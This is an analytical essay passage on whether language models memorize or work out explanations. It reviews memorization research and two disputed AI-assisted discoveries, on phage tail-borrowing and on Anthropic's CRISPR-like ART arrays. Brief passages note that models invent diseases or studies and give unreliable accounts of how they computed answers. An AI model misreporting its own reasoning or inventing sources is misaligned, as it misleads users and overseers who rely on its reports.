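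A small calculation shows why a single memorized example can be useful. Suppose a common picture is worth 3. It appears once with one rare picture, for a total of 10, and once with another, for a total of 5. A learner that remembers both totals can subtract 3 from each to find that the rare pictures are worth 7 and 2, and so 9 together. Zhou and colleagues prove a result of this kind for simple linear models, provided that rare items seldom occur together in training. They add that memorization can hurt when the examples are mislabelled.

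The two results about weight decay are compatible. Sums modulo 113 all follow from a rule, so a network can still compute the individual answers after it stops storing them. But no rule determines the value of an unfamiliar character, so a network can't recover that value once it is lost. Explanations need both kinds of knowledge, which is why a poor memory makes a linker worse. The modeller can work out that compressing a gas heats it, but nobody can work out from the behaviour of molecules that the air on Mars is mostly carbon dioxide.

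Laura Ruis and colleagues found signs of a similar division in larger language models in 2024. They estimated which training documents had most influenced a model's answers. The influential documents often contained the answer to factual questions but usually not to simple mathematical problems. Many of the documents that influenced the mathematical answers showed how to solve such problems with a formula or code, and the same document often influenced many different problems. These documents resemble the Evans's speaker's one piece of knowledge about a name, which helps her understand ten sentences. Ruis and colleagues could search only a sample of the training data, so they may have missed some documents that contained the answers.

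### Which comes first?

The clock network memorized first and generalized later, while the model that learned wrong sums did the reverse. Morris and colleagues concluded that language models generalize once they run out of room to memorize. Two studies from September 2026 complicate this further.

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) uses an invented language with 60 words in six categories of ten. Each sentence has one word from each category. Five of the categories appear in a fixed order, and the sixth comes at the beginning or end, which allows 2 million sentences. A model that gives all 60 words equal probability at every position needs 6 × log₂ 60, or about 35.4 bits, to encode a sentence. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly but memorized no particular sentence needs log₂ 2,000,000, or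 about 20.9 bits. If a model averages fewer than 20.9 bits per sentence on its training sentences, it must have memorized something about them.

At first, training sentences and new sentences approached 20.9 bits together, so the models were learning the grammar. The smallest model stayed there. In the two larger models, training sentences later fell below 20.9 bits and new sentences rose above it, because memorizing the training sentences had caused these models to partly unlearn the language.

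In another experiment, Wang and colleagues fed the models artificial "words" that lay in the empty space between real ones. Early in training, an artificial word near the centre of a category produced the same kind of continuation as the real words in that category. In the largest model, only the real words still did this later in training.

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied real text and found memorization much earlier in training. They followed 128 passages through the training of Pythia models, half of which the finished model could reproduce exactly. In the one-billion-parameter model, the memorized passages began to stand out within the first 1 per cent of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted over 80 per cent of their tokens, almost twice the rate for the comparison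 passages. Its score on a test of basic grammar first levelled off at about the same point. So the model was memorizing passages while, or even before, it learned to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

Networks don't seem to memorize fragments and learn general rules in the same order for all material. In circular arithmetic, the network memorized the table first, perhaps because the table is small and the rule is hard to find. In Wang's language, the network learned the grammar first, perhaps because the grammar is very regular and there are two million sentences to memorize. If this guess is right, we would expect networks to do both at once with ordinary text, which contains both slogans and grammatical patterns.

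The order also depends on what we count as memorizing. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) compare an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker can guess much of it from knowing the language, so she relies less on memory. Like Zhang and colleagues, they therefore compare a model's error on a string when it trains with and without that string, but their baseline is the lowest error, L, that the model ever reached without it. If l is the current error with the string, the score is (L − l)/L, and memorization begins when this rises above zero.

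By this measure, the strings that occur most often tended to be memorized last, because they share so many patterns with other strings that a model could predict them well without having seen them. With a fixed standard of recall, they appear to be memorized first. Ghosh and colleagues also conclude from experiments with 18 open models that a model must memorize some strings to learn a language as well as possible, so one that had memorized none would have stopped learning too soon.

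A model may also store something between a memory and a general ability. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, trained a simple diffusion model on points from a circle. With two training points, it reproduced those points. With 1,000, it learned the whole circle. With nine, it repeatedly produced certain points as if it had memorized them, though they were not in the training data. Pham found the same middle stage in models of real images. If a language model has such states, it could have a stock explanation that nobody ever wrote, and a search of its training data would wrongly suggest that it had worked the explanation out.

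### Changing the rules

We can also test for general procedures without examining a model's internals, by changing a rule that usually holds. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models familiar tasks with one condition altered. For example, the models had to add in base 9, where 36 + 58 is 105 instead of 94, or work with a version of the programming language Python that counts from 1 instead of 0. The models did much better than a system that could only recite would have, but consistently and substantially worse than they did on the usual versions.

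The result suggests that the models used procedures that were partly general and partly tied to familiar cases, as we might expect from a model that adds by several methods at once. People who rarely use base 9 also make more mistakes in it, although most could get the sum right with a pencil and enough time. Scores from 2023 are poor evidence about the models of 2026. Newer models may also have trained on published examples of these tasks, so a fair repeat of the test would have to alter rules that no published work has altered.

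### Three tiers and many routes

Beckmann and Queloz use evidence of this kind to argue that language models have a form of understanding that consists in seeing connections. They divide this understanding into three tiers.

*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has an internal feature that activates for the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the model receives its name, a description in another language or a picture. When researchers amplified this feature and asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

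*State-of-the-world understanding* connects things to facts and can keep track of a changing situation. Othello-GPT is a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without being given the rules or shown a board. Researchers could still read the state of each square from the model's internal activations. When they changed a square's state in those activations, the model chose moves that fit the altered board.

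*Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule, as the clock network did. Beckmann and Queloz link this tier to explanatory understanding, which means knowing why something is so.

They then point out how much this differs from human understanding. Models usually solve a problem by many parallel mechanisms, most of which would fail alone. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes sports in general more likely, while another responds to the name and makes basketball more likely. Even Othello-GPT's representation of the board seems to be partly a patchwork of local rules, such as one that applies only when somebody has just played on a particular square. Researchers also found a circuit that handles the logic of syllogisms correctly, but other routes that respond to whether the statements are plausible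 can override it.

Some philosophers think that real understanding relies on few principles, which would count against a model that uses a thousand rules of thumb. Beckmann and Queloz answer that people look for simple principles because they can't keep a thousand rules in mind, and a model has no such limit. This is a good answer about whether a model can get things right, but it is less convincing for explanations, because other people have to be able to use them. A person can learn to add by carrying the 1, but nobody could learn from a description of the routes Claude 3.5 uses to add. So even a perfectly honest model might do better to give the schoolbook method, as long as it didn't claim to have used it.

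The parallel routes also suggest how the matcher with much richer statistics could succeed more often than luck would explain. Many crude rules can together follow the facts closely, as they do with 36 + 59. No single rule guarantees this, so it has to be tested for each kind of question.

### Only the appearance of explaining?

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They discuss *abduction*, reasoning from an effect to a possible cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. Weak abduction produces a plausible hypothesis, while strong abduction compares several and chooses the best. They argue that language models do neither, and that the models instead produce text with the same form as the many texts they were trained on in which people reason to explanations.

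Floridi and colleagues imagine asking a language model why a car won't start on a cold morning. The model mentions a weak battery and thick engine oil, then says that, based on the description, the battery is the most likely cause. A mechanic might say the same. In their view, the model is stringing together probable sentences about car trouble, and its final judgement is a typical conversational move.

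That may be true of this answer, because the question gives no description to judge by. But suppose the owner adds that he fitted a new battery yesterday and that the headlights are bright. If the model still concludes that the battery is the most likely cause, it was making a conversational move, but if it turns to the oil or the fuel, the description affected its answer. Floridi and colleagues don't make this comparison for this example, although they cite studies in which small changes to a puzzle made models fail.

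Floridi and colleagues base their account of what happens inside models mainly on how models train and generate text. Their description of the process as driven "solely by data correlations" is hard to reconcile with the Texas example unless "correlations" includes passing through an intermediate fact that researchers can swap for another. In that case, the word no longer excludes reasoning. Floridi and colleagues accept that models can recombine known pieces in new ways, but prefer to call this statistical inference. The random choice of words doesn't settle the matter either, since someone who shuffles cards until they form a good explanation also uses chance.

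Floridi and colleagues have a better argument about checking. Models generate explanations but can't test them against the world unless somebody connects them to other systems, so they conclude that we should treat a model's explanation like the opinion of an anonymous forum poster. That is sensible advice about whether to believe the explanation, but testing bears more on whether an explanation is true than on whether someone worked it out. A detective who works out a theory of how a burglar got in has constructed an explanation, even if she never visits the house and the theory turns out to be wrong.

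Their most serious criticism is that models explain too readily. A person may say that she needs more information, while a model often offers a cause anyway, sometimes inventing a disease or study. This is a failure of fit, like explaining why a hailstone gets hot. It shows that a model can produce something in the form of an explanation when there is nothing to explain, but not that it lacks sensitivity to fit when there is something. Similarly, diSessa's students could be wrong about a vacuum cleaner and still work out how things warm up.

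### From sums to explanations

Most of the evidence from inside models concerns arithmetic, factual recall and artificial tasks. Beckmann and Queloz also mention a circuit for medical diagnosis in Claude 3.5, which is closer to explanation because diagnosis involves inferring a cause from symptoms. But naming a disease is still very different from explaining why it produces those symptoms.

The evidence refutes the claim that a system trained to predict the next token can *only* store and recombine sequences, because some such systems have general procedures and useful intermediate steps. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a model uses such procedures when it explains something. Researchers know what to look for when a model adds numbers, because a sum has one correct answer and mathematicians know several ways to reach it. They have no comparable list of procedures for explaining.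 A model could also mix methods within one explanation, reciting the first sentence, working out the second and filling in a template for the third.

Finding a representation of compressed air inside a model while it wrote the pupils' paragraph wouldn't settle the question either, because the model might not have used it. Du's models went on computing correct sums while they gave memorized wrong answers. Researchers would have to alter the representation, as Anthropic's researchers did with Texas, and see whether the paragraph changed.

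## Two disputed scientific explanations

In two recent cases, much of the material in a model's apparently new scientific result already existed. A published paper contained it in the first case, and a biologist says his unpublished thesis did in the second. These results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a model worked something out instead of reciting it.

### Shells that borrow tails

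The first case concerns phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a protein shell that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail attaches only to certain bacteria, so a phage usually infects one species or a few close relatives.

Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called phage-inducible chromosomal islands (PICIs), use phage parts to move between cells. When a phage infects the cell, most PICIs take over some of its shells and tails. One family, the capsid-forming PICIs (cf-PICIs), makes its own shells and takes only the tails. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London found identical cf-PICIs in different species, which was puzzling if each tail fits only a few hosts. The group worked out that cf-PICIs leave the cell as tailless shells full of DNA. Outside, these shells can pick up tails from phages of several species, and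 the tail determines which bacteria they enter next.

Before publishing this answer, Penadés put the question to Google's AI co-scientist. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes it as a group of Gemini-based AI agents that repeatedly generate, criticize and revise hypotheses, which then compete in a tournament. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), the research goal was to find a "specific and novel molecular mechanism" to explain why the same cf-PICI is present in different species, and why this happens easily with cf-PICIs but not with other PICIs.

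The system's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICI shells interact with tails from a wide range of phages. Penadés told the BBC in February 2025 that the system had taken two days and that he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer; Google said it didn't.

New Scientist reported a few weeks later that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same group, which described how cf-PICIs take tails from phages. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published, but in different bits, and that the system had put the bits together.

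| Piece | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| cf-PICIs make their own shells and need only tails | The group's 2023 paper |
| The same cf-PICI occurs in different species, unlike other PICIs | The question |
| The tail largely determines which bacteria a phage can enter | Textbooks |
| The shells can use tails from phages of different species | The system proposed it, and the group had found it but not published it |

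The system therefore supplied the step that joined the pieces, but the question made that step easier. The obvious difference between cf-PICIs and other PICIs is that cf-PICIs have their own shells, and those shells lack only a tail. A reader who notices this is close to the solution. Penadés's group had the same pieces but didn't see the solution at first. New Scientist suggested that they may have missed it because they had assumed that a shell could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. The system may not have taken this apparent limit into account.

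That possibility makes the success harder to interpret. An explainer who considers a limit and sees that nobody has established it is responding to the evidence, while one who never notices the limit may just be lucky that it was false. We could tell them apart by adding to the question that experiments have ruled out tails from other species. A system sensitive to explanatory fit should then give up the hypothesis or give reasons to doubt the experiments.

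### A worse hypothesis from the same system

The system's other hypotheses are also evidence about how it joins pieces. Penadés told the BBC that it had offered four more, all of which made sense, and that his group was now working on one they had never considered. A random ranking of the five hypotheses would put the right one first one time in five, so the fact that the system did so is only weak evidence that it ranks hypotheses well.

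*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* includes one agent's shortened review of a different hypothesis for the same question. The hypothesis is that cf-PICIs spread partly because their shells bind to many kinds of bacteria, and partly by traveling inside outer membrane vesicles, small bubbles that some bacteria shed. The part about shells at least addresses the question, since other PICIs don't make their own shells. But a vesicle could presumably carry the DNA of any PICI, so vesicles alone can't explain why cf-PICIs are special.

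One of several observations the review cites for this hypothesis is that PICIs insert themselves into the bacterial chromosome at sites that phages don't use. The review argues that travelling in vesicles makes cf-PICIs less dependent on phages, which would explain why they have their own sites. But the observation is about PICIs in general, so it can't help explain a difference between cf-PICIs and the rest. How DNA enters a cell also needn't affect where it inserts itself afterwards. The agent attached a true fact about the right subject to a hypothesis that the fact hardly supports, much as the matcher would.

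The same system thus produced one hypothesis that fits the question closely and one that fits it only in part. The question's contrast between cf-PICIs and other PICIs serves as a small fit test. The hypothesis about tails passes, because ordinary PICIs travel in particles built from one phage's parts, whereas a cf-PICI shell can later join a tail from another phage. We can't test further with a record of only one question and a ranked list of answers. The rest of the fit test would require asking the question again with different facts. The shared-parts test would require correcting one fact, such as that cf-PICIs make their own shells, and checking whether the system's answers to other questions change too. The ability test would require its answers about similar cases.

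### Repeats beside an enzyme

The second case began on 23 September 2026 with Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and scientists have turned it into a tool for editing genes. The bacterial system includes a row of repeated DNA sequences. The cell copies this row into short pieces of RNA, which guide a cutting enzyme to matching DNA.

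Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* (2026) explains that the agents were instructed to look for undescribed partner genes next to the enzymes, but the instructions didn't mention repeats. One agent sent another to check the DNA just in front of the genes that encode an unusual group of these enzymes. The second agent loaded that DNA as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and wrote that it could see an array of repeats "by eye". It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps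 between them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

Anthropic named the combination of enzyme, partner gene and repeats ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Several parts of it were familiar:

| Piece | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The enzyme, with a non-coding stretch of DNA beside it | A 2021 paper in the Journal of Virology on a phage called MarsHill |
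| Such enzymes often work with a partner protein and non-coding RNA | Earlier research on bacteria |
| The idea of looking for partner genes nearby | The scientists' instructions |
| What a CRISPR array looks like | Textbooks |
| The non-coding stretch consists of regular repeats | An agent that read the DNA |

Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* identifies the 2021 paper as the one that described the enzyme. Anthropic didn't hide that the enzyme was known. According to the Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the company claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognize the repeats and the extra protein. The grouping also follows a known pattern. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write in their preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with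 tandem repeat arrays*, that bacterial genomes often place a reverse transcriptase with a partner protein and non-coding RNA. The agents found a new enzyme family that fits this pattern, but their observation that the non-coding part is an array did not come from it.

### Had Claude seen the finding before?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says this observation wasn't new either. His objection became widely known through a New York Times article, which also appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He says he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year ago. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he had also uploaded drafts of his thesis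 and manuscripts to Claude and worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

In a later interview in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), Mestre said that Claude could also access parts of his Google Drive and Slack messages. He stressed that the overlap went beyond similar proteins to the same genes in the same viruses, which his group calls "jumbotrons". But he said he couldn't be certain that the result drew on his work.

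The overlap by itself is weak evidence of copying, because two groups that examine the same viruses should find the same genes. Shared details that don't come from the viruses themselves would be much better evidence, such as the name "jumbotrons" or a mistake that occurs only in Mestre's drafts.

Anthropic's own repeat runs are more informative. SMARTmania reports that the team ran the whole search ten more times and the agents found the same enzymes nearly every time. But they never loaded the DNA in front of the genes, and they missed the repeats in all ten runs. If the model had memorized that these enzymes come with an array, we would expect it to mention the array, or at least look for it, in some of these runs. If each run had an even chance of recalling the array, the probability of all ten missing it would be 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. If the chance were only one in ten,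 the probability would be 35 per cent. The repeat runs are therefore evidence against the model remembering Mestre's work well, but they don't rule out a weak memory.

The best models did recognize the array in at least 90 per cent of trials when the team gave them the DNA directly. They may have read the repeats off the sequence, or they may have had a memory that only the sequence triggers. To test which, researchers could swap A with C and G with T throughout the sequence and remove the virus's name. This would preserve every repeat but make a memory of this particular virus much less useful.

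Yoon and colleagues also looked inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, and attribute the recognition to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. If these signals respond to repeats in any DNA, the model used a general procedure rather than a stored finding. The signals still wouldn't explain why the first agent sent the second one to that stretch of DNA. The session transcripts may contain a reason, but it could be as unreliable as Claude 3.5's account of how it adds numbers.

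On this evidence, the agent probably saw the repeats for itself. It was partly lucky to look in that place, since ten further searches didn't look there, but recognizing what was there was not luck.

### A discovery without an explanation

Nobody knows what ART does. The repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. Fifteen minutes after one staphylococcus phage infects a cell, these RNAs make up as much as 8 per cent of all the RNA copied from the phage's DNA, according to other scientists' earlier published measurements. This makes it likely that the array does something, but it doesn't show that the RNAs guide the enzyme. Anthropic's team hasn't even shown that the enzyme is active.

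The suggestion that ART might work like CRISPR therefore comes from a template that fits imperfectly. ART has no nearby *cas* genes, which encode CRISPR's cutting enzymes, and the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 letters long instead of about 30. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes the geneticist Aaron Engelhart as saying that the results don't "provide a mechanistic picture of exactly what's happening". The array may also have nothing to do with the enzyme, so it is still partly unclear what an explanation would have to cover.

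So we can learn little from the three tests here. We could apply the fit test to the observation by removing the repeats and checking that the agent no longer reports them, but this would test whether it can read a sequence. To apply the test to an explanation, we would need a proposed mechanism, and we could then ask what should happen if someone deleted the array or disabled the enzyme. The ability test has the same problem. The internal signals come closest to passing the shared-parts test, because one way of detecting repeats could serve for many viruses, but that shared part would be used to notice the repeats rather than explain them.

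### Who gets the credit

The newspaper dispute is mostly about credit for a discovery, which usually depends on who found something first, who made it public and who showed that it was true. Whether somebody constructed an explanation depends on how they produced it. An explanation that is new to the thinker may be old to everyone else, so somebody can construct an explanation without earning credit for a discovery.

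In the phage case, Penadés's group deserves the credit for discovery because it had the answer first and did the experiments that support it. The AI system tested nothing. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* warns that people can mistake a ready-to-test hypothesis for a broader discovery. The system could still have constructed the explanation, just as a student can work out a proof that her teacher already has but hasn't shown her.

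With ART, there may be a discovery to credit, but no one has constructed an explanation yet. Discoveries in biology commonly come before their explanations. In 1987, Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues reported the repeats now called CRISPR, and experiments showed about twenty years later that the repeats belong to an immune system. Ishino's group deserves credit for finding them, though it couldn't explain their function.

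Human direction also affects who gets credit. Anthropic said its scientists gave only high-level direction. Mestre replies in Sabah that the agents had a narrow biological problem and a data set that experts had already processed. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, whom Recul quotes, says such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. These are good reasons to doubt the word "autonomous" and to divide the credit differently. But the agents may still have worked something out, just as a student can write a thesis after a supervisor chooses the topic and data. Whether the agents constructed an explanation depends on whether their instructions already contained the joining step. The instructions contained part of it, the search for a partner gene, but not the repeats.

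If Mestre publishes dated records showing that his group found the array first, he should get credit for that, but the records alone wouldn't change what the agent did when it read the DNA. Evidence that his drafts were in Claude's training data would matter both for credit and for judging what the agent did, because the agent might then have known what to look for. Recul reports that Mestre doesn't claim he can show this, and that no outsider can yet compare his unpublished work with Anthropic's.
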